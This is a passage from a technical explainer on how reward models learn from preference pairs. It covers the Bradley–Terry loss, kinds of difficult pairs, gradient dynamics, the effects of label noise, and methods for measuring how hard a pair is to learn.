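# Why reward models learn clear preferences quickly and subtle trade-offs slowly

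## Reward models, preference pairs and the different meanings of "hard"

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges. A programmer can write a rule to check a sum, but nobody has a rule for whether an explanation is clear or a refusal tactful, and people cannot rate every response a language model produces during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers. Errors in the reward model therefore affect the systems that developers build with it.

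Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that a rater chose. The reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later chat assistants, learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The label doesn't record why the rater chose that response, and often doesn't record how strongly they preferred it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) points out that a rater may have weighed helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity against one another, but the model receives only a single comparison.

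### From pairs to scores

Developers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions and add a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a score. Nobody supplies target scores. They have to come out of the comparisons, and that takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Every item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers item A to item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r, and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)), gives

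P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

The right side depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, because the factor exp(100) is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better.

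Training adjusts the network's weights so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The difference inside the brackets is the predicted margin. At a margin of 0, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. At −2, the model ranks the pair incorrectly and the loss is 2.13. The margin also determines how strongly a pair affects the model at each training step.

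The formula is an assumption about how people choose, known in economics and psychology as the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, kept the logistic curve but changed its input. They had people compare short stretches of behaviour in a simulated grid world. A score for how far each stretch departed from the best available decisions predicted their choices better than the usual sum of rewards did.

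With responses to a prompt, a different limitation matters more. The formula represents the difference between two responses as a single number, so a probability near one half can only mean that their scores are close. It can't separately represent raters who hold firm and opposite views. When each pair is labeled with one choice, the label also omits the strength of the preference, so a near-tie and an overwhelming preference enter the loss in the same form. The loss that Knox and colleagues use does at least allow a half-and-half label for a pair on which a person has no preference.

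The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy doesn't measure the margin between the two scores, so a correct ranking by 0.01 counts as much as one by 10.

Much of the evidence on which pairs are easy or hard to learn comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from RLHF, which maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model before preference training. That problem has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to give the reward as r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the trained model, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability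 under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The first term is the implicit reward, which is positive when training has made a response more probable. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss, and predicted margin and ranking accuracy are defined as before. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) writes the implicit reward as a sum over all the tokens of a response, whereas a separate reward model computes its score from one layer at the end, so results on DPO are good but not conclusive evidence about reward models.

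### Five kinds of difficulty

Some pairs are hard because the two responses are about equally good. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between assistant replies, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. In one pair, the user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected reply asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average margin for this pair was 0.0027. A rater might well choose differently on another day, and a model can learn very little from such a pair. On held-out pairs with average margins near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the original label 54.4% of the time, little better than chance.

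Raters can also disagree when each has a definite preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets that keep the individual votes, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses style and other factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it is a matter of personal preference. People who want detail and people who want brevity will choose differently, without either being wrong. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some raters found one response significantly better while others found the opposite. Averaging such votes makes the responses look tied, even though no rater considered them equal.

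A wrong label makes a pair hard in a third way. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair whose prompt asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip along Alaska's Inside Passage. The rejected response only punctuates the line, while the chosen one also adds a long travel description that nobody requested. Gao, Li and colleagues judge the label likely wrong. Most readers would decide this pair in seconds but find it difficult to agree with the label.

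Researchers disagree about how many labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues treat the low agreement in two well-known datasets (about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers) as a sign of incorrect and ambiguous data. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and concluded that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts had influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, which they attribute to individual taste and not to annotation errors. The three authors who classified the disagreements agreed only moderately with one another, but their work is enough to show that a low agreement rate does not measure how many labels are mistaken. The pairs with the lowest average margins provide better evidence of mistakes. On the lowest 500 held-out pairs, GPT-4's choice matched the original label only 16.4% of the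 time, although GPT-4 and the ten reward models may favour the same kinds of response.

Some pairs are hard because the responses look alike. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes two one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differ in a single word. In the correct one, the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and in the false one, quantum entanglement. An eight-billion-parameter reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. This counts as a success in ranking accuracy, although the margin corresponds to a probability of barely more than 50% that the correct explanation is preferred.

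The last kind is conflict between criteria, where each response is better in a different respect. In another MultiPref pair, a user designing a video game about overthrowing the US government asks which concepts to include. One response declines, and the other answers enthusiastically. The first is more cautious and the second more helpful, so a rater must decide how much each quality should count, and the label does not show how the rater weighed them.

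These difficulties often coincide, but none of them implies the others. Raters who weigh caution and helpfulness differently will split over the video game, so that conflict pair is probably also a close pair. The two sentences about Schrödinger's cat are almost the same text, but they differ greatly in quality because one is false, and anyone who knows the physics would make the same choice. The two necklace answers look very different, yet they divide people. A conflict pair can also have a clear winner. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks for a singer's home address. One response supplies it, and the other refuses on legal and ethical grounds. Literal helpfulness favors the first and safety favors the second, but few raters would hesitate to choose the refusal, and the ten reward models of Wang and colleagues scored it 9.16 higher on average. The mislabelled ferry pair would become a clear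 pair if somebody swapped the label.

More training examples may help with only some kinds of hard pairs. They may teach a model to tell superposition from entanglement, or how raters trade helpfulness against safety, but they cannot make one of two interchangeable questions about running better than the other. If a pair is hard because its label is wrong, the label needs correcting. When raters disagree for good reasons, a single score will misrepresent some of their preferences, however well the model fits the data.

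### What the common labels refer to

Research papers rarely keep the five apart, and the same word often covers different things.

"Small margin" and "small reward gap" usually mean that a model scores two responses as close in quality. Qi and colleagues call a pair difficult when an already trained DPO model assigns its two responses nearly equal implicit rewards, and they describe such pairs as boundary cases on which the model is uncertain. However, they rank pairs by the signed gap, not its absolute size, so a pair whose rejected response scores much higher than the chosen one counts as harder than an exact tie. In their theoretical argument they set negative gaps aside as undesirable inversions, but their selection rule picks those pairs first. This could matter a good deal, because about a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a negative average margin in the ensemble of Wang and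 colleagues. If the four datasets that Qi and colleagues used contain even half that proportion, every pair in the hardest tenth has a negative gap, and wrong labels and scoring errors are concentrated among such pairs.

"Difficult example" usually means a pair that a model fits badly, whatever the cause. Gao and colleagues apply the term to pairs with a high loss under DPO models that did not train on them. Their examples show how mixed the category is. In the easiest pairs, one answer is plain and the other is full of giggles and bouncing. Around the sixtieth percentile, the labels are correct but the tasks demand skill, such as adding 62,944,725 to 438,869,736,559,012 or translating Japanese into Filipino. The pairs at the very top are probably mislabelled, including the ferry trip. The addition is hard in a different sense, because the difficulty lies more in the model than in the pair.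 Anyone with a calculator can check the answer, and a stronger model might be able to as well.

"Subtle" has two common and nearly opposite uses. For Liu and colleagues, a pair is subtle when a small change in wording determines whether an answer is correct, so informed raters should all agree. Oprea and Bâra use the word for slight, subjective differences between two imperfect answers, where raters can be expected to disagree. Low ranking accuracy is a failure on the first kind of pair, but on the second it may only reflect disagreement in the labels.

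The meaning of "ambiguous" also varies. Wang and colleagues use it for pairs whose average margin is near zero. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a paper on training reward models with noisy data, calls the half of the pairs with the most variable loss "ambiguous" and the half with the highest loss "non-robust". Loss can vary widely even on a pair that people find obvious, for instance if a model gets it wrong at first and learns it later.

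Finally, in benchmark names, "hard" mostly means that the better response is the less appealing one. RM-Bench's "hard accuracy" covers comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style because it is longer or more elaborately formatted. In the cat example, adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false answer's score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer. RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, has a 456-pair subset called Chat-Hard. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on reward models that write out their judgements, describes these pairs as adversarial instructions where the better response is less flattering or an outright refusal.

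## What the training loss does with clear and close pairs

Training on the Bradley–Terry loss widens the margins of clear pairs first, even though the loss has no term for how clear a preference is. This happens because of the loss's gradient, which determines how far and in what direction each pair moves the network's weights.

### The pull of a single label

Let m be the predicted margin and q = σ(m) the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. The loss on the pair is −log σ(m). The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the slope of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − q). One step of gradient descent therefore changes the weights by

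learning rate × (1 − q) × gradient of m.

The last factor is the direction in which the margin rises fastest. It equals the gradient of the chosen response's score minus that of the rejected response's score, so it is small when the network represents the two responses almost identically. The factor 1 − q is the model's error on the pair. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. Because it never exceeds 1, even a badly misranked pair gets at most twice the weight of one with a margin of 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the same factor for DPO, where each step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable.

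### Averaging over many labels

A different rater might have chosen the other response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) therefore treats a recorded label as one draw from an underlying preference probability, which averaging many votes would estimate. Let p be the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, and let q now be the model's prediction of p. A label for A pushes the margin up with weight 1 − q, and a label for B pushes it down with weight q. The average push is

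p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

At the start of training the model can't yet tell the responses apart, so q is about 0.5 and each label pushes with a weight of about 0.5. Opposing labels on the same pair cancel. Out of 100 labels on a clear pair with 95% agreement, 95 push one way and 5 push the other, leaving a net 90 and an average weight of 0.45 per label. On a close pair with 55% agreement, the net is 10 and the average weight is 0.05, nine times less.

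*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyzes a simplified reward model that stores a separate score for each item. It proves that if all scores start equal, the gap between two items' scores after one gradient step is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). An item's score therefore hardly moves if raters have compared it only a few times, even if it won or lost every comparison.

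As training raises q towards p, the average pull shrinks to zero. It reaches zero at a margin of 2.94 for the clear pair and 0.20 for the close pair. The clear pair loses its advantage long before its pull reaches zero. Once the model gives it a probability of 90%, at a margin of about 2.2, its pull has fallen to 0.05, the same as the close pair's pull at the start.

Clear pairs reach any fixed margin sooner than close pairs, provided both can reach it, but they take longer to approach their correct probabilities. Suppose each pair trains alone, at the same rate, on a large number of votes. When the close pair is halfway to its target, its margin is 0.1. The clear pair's margin is then about 0.9, which is nine times as large but less than a third of the way to its own target. The convergence bound that Zhu and colleagues derive for a variant of this training also contains the factor p(1 −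 p), so the exact probability takes longer to fit for a clear pair than for a close one.

### Why margins keep growing

Most datasets have only one label for each pair, and the loss for that label is lowest at a predicted probability of 1, whatever the value of p. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the model could reach a probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward. The factor 1 − q shrinks but never becomes zero, so every further pass over the data raises the margin a little more. For a pair trained alone, raising the margin from 5 to 6 takes about 2.7 times as many steps as raising it from 4 to 5.

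Zhu and colleagues show how a single comparison can distort the fitted rewards, using three items where the first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The data compare the first item with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The fitted gap between the first two items is near the correct value. The first item beats the third with probability 0.73, which makes the best-fitting gap between them plus infinity, and loses with probability 0.27, which makes it minus infinity. A close pair with only one label also has an infinite best-fitting gap, and at 55% agreement that label favors the minority choice 45% of the time.

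In an experiment with neural networks, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF pairs. A larger reward model had relabelled the pairs by drawing choices at random from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes over the data. Loss on new pairs rose as the models kept fitting individual labels and eventually memorised them. When the researchers gradually replaced the labels with each model's own predicted probabilities, the loss kept falling. Stopping early has a similar effect because it gives the models little time to learn large margins from accidental labels.

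### What a vote on a close pair is worth

The average pull makes close pairs look almost useless, but a standard statistical measure ranks them highest. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the outcome. For the reward gap between A and B, the slope is 1 − p after a vote for A and −p after a vote for B, so the information in one vote is

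p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p), where p is the rate of agreement, is 0.2475 at 55% agreement and 0.0475 at 95%. By this measure, a vote on the close pair is about five times as informative as a vote on the clear one. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares an uneven contest to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, whose result reveals little about either player's skill.

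The same number of votes can measure a close pair's gap more precisely than a clear pair's and still leave its sign less certain. After n votes, the standard error of the estimated gap, its typical random error, is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). With 100 votes, it is 0.20 for the close pair and 0.46 for the clear pair. The close pair's gap is also only 0.20, so its sign remains uncertain. The clear pair's gap is 2.94, more than six times its error, so there is almost no doubt about which response is better.

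When 55% of people prefer one response to another, it takes about 380 votes to establish which one the majority prefers. With that many votes, the expected lead over an even split is 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, though only about half of such samples would reach it. When 95% agree, a handful of votes is enough, because an evenly divided population would produce six unanimous votes only about 3% of the time.

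No ordinary preference dataset has 380 votes on each close pair. A reward model can still learn some close preferences because it doesn't estimate each pair separately. The same weights score every response, so labels on different pairs add up when the pairs differ in the same features. Shen, Sun and Ton write this out for the last layer of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of internal features. If d is the list of differences between the two responses' features, the information about the weights is

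sum over all pairs of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ,

where d dᵀ is the table of products of every two entries of d. A pair is informative when its outcome is uncertain and its responses differ a lot. These requirements usually conflict, since a large difference in features tends to make the winner obvious, and Shen, Sun and Ton recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward.

If the reward depends on only one feature, the formula puts the most information about that feature's weight at a reward gap of about 2.4, where 92% of raters agree. A vote on a pair with 95% agreement carries about 41 times as much information about the weight as a vote on a pair with 55% agreement, because the responses in the close pair barely differ in that feature. A model can therefore learn from clear pairs how to judge close ones. For example, if it learns from large errors how much accuracy matters, it can apply the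 same weight to a small error, provided its features reflect that error.

Other pairs are close because large differences in helpfulness and safety cancel out. Then d is large and p is near one half, so by the same formula these conflict pairs are very informative about how one weight compares with the other. Clear pairs can't always replace them. Zhao warns that a dataset in which every rejected response is obviously bad may teach crude preferences about refusals and format but not subtle truthfulness.

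Pooling also explains how a model can learn from labels that are individually often wrong. If 380 different pairs share a feature that sways 55% of raters, one label on each provides about as much evidence as 380 votes on one pair. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests learning from such labels with 300,000 comparisons, drawing each label once from Bradley–Terry probabilities and then keeping it fixed. This reversed 33.6% of the noiseless labels. Models of several sizes still followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though a little less tightly. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons than noiseless labels require, which fits the idea that the errors cancel over many comparisons.

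### The accuracy ceiling

Even a perfect model of the raters can't predict every label. It does best by picking the response that most raters prefer, which matches a new rater's choice with probability max(p, 1 − p). The highest expected accuracy on a test set with one label per pair is therefore the average of max(p, 1 − p) over the pairs. If half the pairs have 95% agreement and half have 55%, that maximum is 75%. On the close half alone it is 55%, so a model that scores 55% there may have nothing left to learn. In the 300,000 comparisons above, a model that had learned every true preference would have matched only 66.4% of the labels.

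This ceiling differs from the rate at which raters agree with one another. Two people drawn from the same population agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.905 for the clear pair and 0.505 for the close one. In the mixed set they would agree on 70.5% of pairs, somewhat below the ceiling, because a perfect model always predicts the majority choice and a second rater sometimes disagrees with it. If average agreement is a, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, depending on how agreement varies from pair to pair. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers is therefore consistent with a ceiling between about 73% and 84%. Agreement was much lower in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), where 50 online participants agreed with existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. That would put the ceiling between 56% and 67% if the participants and the original raters had the same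 preferences.

The ceiling applies only when the test labels are single human choices. Benchmarks with verified correct answers have no such limit, nor do comparisons on which all raters agree.

### Random label flips

Raters also make slips, and files get corrupted. The simplest model of such errors reverses each label with the same probability ε, whatever the pair contains. The chance that the recorded label favors A then becomes

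p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so that p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flipping labels moves every preference towards an even split by the same proportion. As long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the majority preference in each pair and the order of the pairs stay the same. At a flip rate of 30%, each preference's distance from an even split shrinks to 40% of what it was.

| | Clear pair | Clear pair, 30% flips | Close pair | Close pair, 30% flips |
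|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a label favors the better response | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average pull at the start | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Margin at which the average pull is zero | 2.94 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Votes needed to establish the sign | a handful | about 26 | about 380 | about 2,400 |

The clear pair still has nine times as strong an effect on training as the close pair, but both need many more labels. Pooling can easily supply the 26 labels needed for the clear pair, but the 2,400 needed for the close pair may be more than the dataset holds for the features involved. Random flips should therefore do little damage to clear preferences, but they should reduce the model's confidence and, when data are limited, prevent it from learning close preferences.

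If the flip rate ε is known, a corrected loss can remove the bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for DPO that takes (1 − ε) times the loss for the recorded label, subtracts ε times the loss for the reversed label, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. The division restores the average signal but also magnifies the random errors. At a flip rate of 50%, the divisor is zero and the labels contain no information.

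In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS and SafeRLHF) and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. The researchers conclude that performance remains unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are wrong.

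That conclusion is too favorable to some of the models, because the percentages are shares of peak accuracy, and random guessing alone would reach a large share. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would reach 71% of the peak. Keeping 95.4% of the peak would mean an accuracy of 67%, a small loss. A 7-billion-parameter model kept 78.9% on HH-RLHF. With a 70% peak, that would mean an accuracy of 55%, and the model would have lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The same model kept over 93% on UltraFeedback and LMSYS, so the effect of flips varies by dataset.

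As the formula implies, the predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5 as the flip rate rose, but most predictions did not reverse. This reduced calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. The improvement has little value in itself, since a model that answered 50% to everything would have no calibration error. On RewardBench, the chat and safety scores held steady until about 40% of labels were flipped. Most of the models were too weak on the Chat-Hard and reasoning subsets for any effect to show, so this experiment does not establish how noise affects harder comparisons.

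*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives some evidence on how label noise affects clear and close pairs. It replaces a share of the labels with random ones, about half of which will be correct by chance, so replacing 50% is roughly like flipping 25%. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter replaced, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them. Going from a quarter to three quarters replaced, the safety score fell from 88.5% to 74.3%, still well above chance, while Chat-Hard fell from 67.8% to 54.8%, close to guessing. The reasoning score fell from 72.2% to 61.9% and then returned to 72.4%, which suggests that individual scores vary a good deal by chance. Another limitation is that Chat-Hard tests unappealing correct answers rather than close pairs as such.

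Wu trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, flipping up to half of the labels and measuring both accuracy and margins. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average margin on test pairs shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16.3% for the small model and 32.6% for the large one. By the formula above, the fitted margin should halve at about 15% flips for a pair with 95% agreement and at 25% for a nearly even pair. The small model is within this range, but the large model's margins shrank more slowly than the formula predicts, and the simple account doesn't explain why.

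Smaller margins would be harmless if the scores stayed in the same order. Wu tested this by having each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, with the model trained on clean labels as the judge. Picking the top score depends only on order, so shrinking all the scores uniformly would not have changed the picks. But the benefit of picking declined as the flip rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. Noise had therefore changed the ranking of competing responses, even at flip rates where accuracy on ordinary test pairs looked nearly normal.

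### Noise that depends on the pair

Real labelling mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance that a label is flipped as a function of the content and the relationship between the two responses. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses noise that increases towards the boundary between preferred and non-preferred examples. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also predicts more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Its estimates of noise in public datasets range from slight to nearly 50%, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%. Like agreement rates, these estimates depend on how much disagreement one counts as error.

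Uneven label noise can widen the difference between clear and close pairs. If raters mislabel 2% of clear pairs and 40% of close ones, the probability that a label favors the preferred response falls from 0.95 to 0.93 for a clear pair and from 0.55 to 0.51 for a close one. At the start of training, the clear pair then has 43 times the average pull of the close one, instead of nine times.

One of Wu's experiments does not fit this picture. He flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the highest margins or those with the lowest. Flipping the high-margin pairs left the signal largely intact and reversed 23% of the model's test preferences, while flipping the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal and reversed 40%. By the gradient argument, flipping the high-margin pairs should have done more harm, since it reverses the strongest preferences in the data and the model would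 rank those pairs against their new labels, which keeps 1 − q large. Wu's explanation is that close calls supply a disproportionate part of what a reward model learns. It is also possible that the clearest pairs have distinctive features, so a network can fit their reversed labels without changing how it scores everything else, whereas low-margin pairs share their features with most of the test set.

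## How the difficulty of a pair or a dataset is measured

Wu sorted pairs by their margins. Researchers also measure difficulty by collecting more votes, scoring the two responses with a finished model, or recording when a model in training starts to rank a pair correctly. These methods often disagree about the same pair, and each lumps together some of the five kinds of difficulty. A claim that "hard pairs" help or harm training therefore depends on how difficulty was measured.

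### Votes and ratings

The most direct way to measure a pair's difficulty is to have several people compare the two responses. If k of n raters choose response A, the estimated preference probability is k/n, and agreement is the larger of k/n and 1 − k/n. Some datasets also include an average score for how much better the chosen response is, with each rater's score counted as positive or negative depending on which response they chose. The Bradley–Terry model represents both agreement and strength of preference by the difference in reward, so a stronger preference always means a more lopsided expected vote. But real raters can agree fully on a weak preference, as when all ten find one response slightly clearer.

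Agreement between annotators is an unreliable measure of difficulty when few people vote on each pair. With three votes, the result is unanimous 26% of the time if 55% of people prefer one response, and 86% of the time if 95% do. More votes cost more money. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about $0.67 for each sample a person annotates.

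A split vote can come from a near-tie, different tastes, or raters who can't check an answer, as with the two sentences about Schrödinger's cat. An isolated wrong label on a clear pair shows up as soon as other people vote.

### Scores from a finished model

An external reward gap needs no extra votes. A reward model that has finished training scores both responses, and the gap is

g = s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected),

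where s is the score and x the prompt. This takes two forward passes, meaning that the network reads each response once. A large positive gap marks a pair that the scorer finds easy. A gap near zero can mean that the responses are equally good or that the scorer can't detect the difference. A negative gap can mean a wrong label or a mistake by the scorer.

Gao and colleagues checked whether such gaps predict which pairs a DPO model fits badly. They divided pairs into three groups by the loss of models that had not trained on them, then compared the groups' score gaps from ArmoRM, a public reward model, and their rating gaps from GPT-4. The hardest group tended towards longer responses and negative gaps, but the three distributions overlapped heavily, so the gap is a poor guide to how hard any single pair will be for a given model. Gao and colleagues also call the trends statistically insignificant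 because of the overlap, but overlap alone doesn't establish that.

Qi and colleagues take the gap from the implicit rewards of a finished DPO model:

g = β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)).

The formula is the same as for DPO's predicted margin, but it uses a model whose weights are fixed and which is usually not the one the developer wants to train. Computing the gap takes four forward passes per pair, because two models each process two responses. On a dataset of 77,000 pairs, computing the gaps, selecting a tenth of the pairs and training on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset.

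Since the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, response length can affect the gap between the two rewards. Suppose the chosen response has a reward of 4 over 400 tokens and the rejected one has 3 over 100 tokens. The gap is +1, but the rejected response's reward per token is three times as high. Qi and colleagues tried dividing each reward by the response's length but kept the undivided reward, which gave slightly better training data. The hardest pairs by that measure had responses about 7% longer than the dataset's average.

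Qi and colleagues also state that different selector models rank pairs in much the same order. They used three selectors to choose a tenth of a dataset each, and reward models trained on the three subsets scored within about one percentage point of one another. This evidence is indirect, because quite different subsets could produce equally good reward models. For one selector, they also compared an instruction-tuned Gemma model with its raw base model, so the gap includes everything instruction tuning changed, not only preferences.

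A gap can't show whether two responses are equally good or equally bad. The Alignment Data Map of Lee and colleagues adds this information. For each prompt it takes the scores of all available responses and computes

quality = average of the scores,
variability = average of (score − quality)².

The scores can come from a reward model, from a language model acting as judge, or from each response's similarity to a reference answer written by a stronger model, which costs about $0.005 per sample. Variability does not measure quality, because two excellent answers can have the same low variability as two useless ones.

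With only two responses, variability equals (g/2)², where g is the gap between their rewards. It ranks pairs by the size of the gap but ignores its sign, so a pair appears at the same point on the map whether its label is right or wrong. The map doesn't use labels because it is meant for choosing prompts and responses before anyone has labelled them.

For data that already have labels, Lee and colleagues add a separate check, the cosine similarity between the labels and the scores:

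(sum of score × label) / (√(sum of scores²) × √(sum of labels²)).

Low values are treated as a sign of bad labels. In one example, a prompt asks for only the name of the singer of a song in the film *Overboard*. In UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4, the only response that gives just the correct name, LaVern Baker, has a rating of 2.75, while two responses with wrong names have ratings of 3.25 and 3.0. The similarity scores are 1.0 for the correct response and at most 0.22 for the others.

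The check finds a real error here, but cosine similarity is a weak test for ratings of this kind. It is 0.67 for this prompt, and would be only 0.74 if the same four GPT-4 ratings exactly followed the order of the scores. Most of the low value comes from the wide spread of the scores, which would also explain why Lee and colleagues find low values mainly where variability is high or quality is low. An ordinary correlation, which subtracts the averages first, separates the two cases much better, giving −0.17 for the actual ratings and 0.85 for the reordered ones. When Lee and colleagues used the scores to relabel the lowest 1% of UltraFeedback, the models trained on it did better on six of eight measures, mostly by small amounts.

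### Following a pair through training

Apart from DCRM, the remaining measures of single pairs depend on how a model learns. For example, a held-out pair might have predicted margins of −0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at five checkpoints. The logistic function converts these margins into probabilities of 0.45, 0.52, 0.62, 0.67 and 0.71 for the rater's choice.

Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classification data, summarises such a series by its mean and spread. If q₁ to q_E are the probabilities that the model gives to the recorded label at E checkpoints,

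confidence = (q₁ + … + q_E) / E,
variability = the standard deviation of q₁ to q_E.

The pair above has a confidence of 0.60 and a variability of 0.10. Examples with high confidence and low variability count as easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability as hard to learn, and those with high variability as ambiguous. The method requires little beyond the training run, because a developer only has to save the probabilities after each pass. The original version uses training examples, so later probabilities partly reflect memorisation. Neither confidence nor variability depends on the order of the probabilities, so a pair that the model steadily learns and one that it steadily forgets can have the same values for both.

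The learned step does use the order. For a pair with predicted margin m(t) at step t, Gao and colleagues define it as

the smallest step T such that m(t) > δ for every t > T,

with a threshold δ of 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. The example pair has a learned step of 2, because its margin stays above 0.4 after the second checkpoint. They compute it only on held-out pairs, so that it doesn't depend on when a pair appeared in the training data. It is expensive, since the model has to score every test pair after every update.

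A pair that never settles above the threshold gets the last step as its learned step, because no later step can break the condition. A pair that dips below 0.4 at the end gets the same value, so the learned step can't be used to tell whether a pair was learned late or never learned.

The threshold may also be unfair to short answers. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01 in their main DPO experiments, so a margin of 0.4 requires a difference of 40 between the two responses' log-probability ratios. In long responses, hundreds of tokens can each contribute a little to that difference, but a pair of one-word answers would need an enormous change in probability.

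### Loss on unseen pairs and usable information

Gao and colleagues use validation loss as a cheaper substitute. They split the data into two random halves, train a model on each half, and let each model score the pairs in the other half:

validation loss = −log σ(m), with m from a model that did not train on the pair.

They repeat the split three times and average the three losses for each pair. This requires training six models on half the data each, which is about as much work as three full training runs, but each model scores each unseen pair only once. If the example pair's last checkpoint came from one of these models, the pair's loss would be −log(0.71), or about 0.34 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Testing models only on pairs they weren't trained on keeps memorisation out of the measure, whereas counterfactual memorisation quantifies it by comparing models trained with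 and without the pair.

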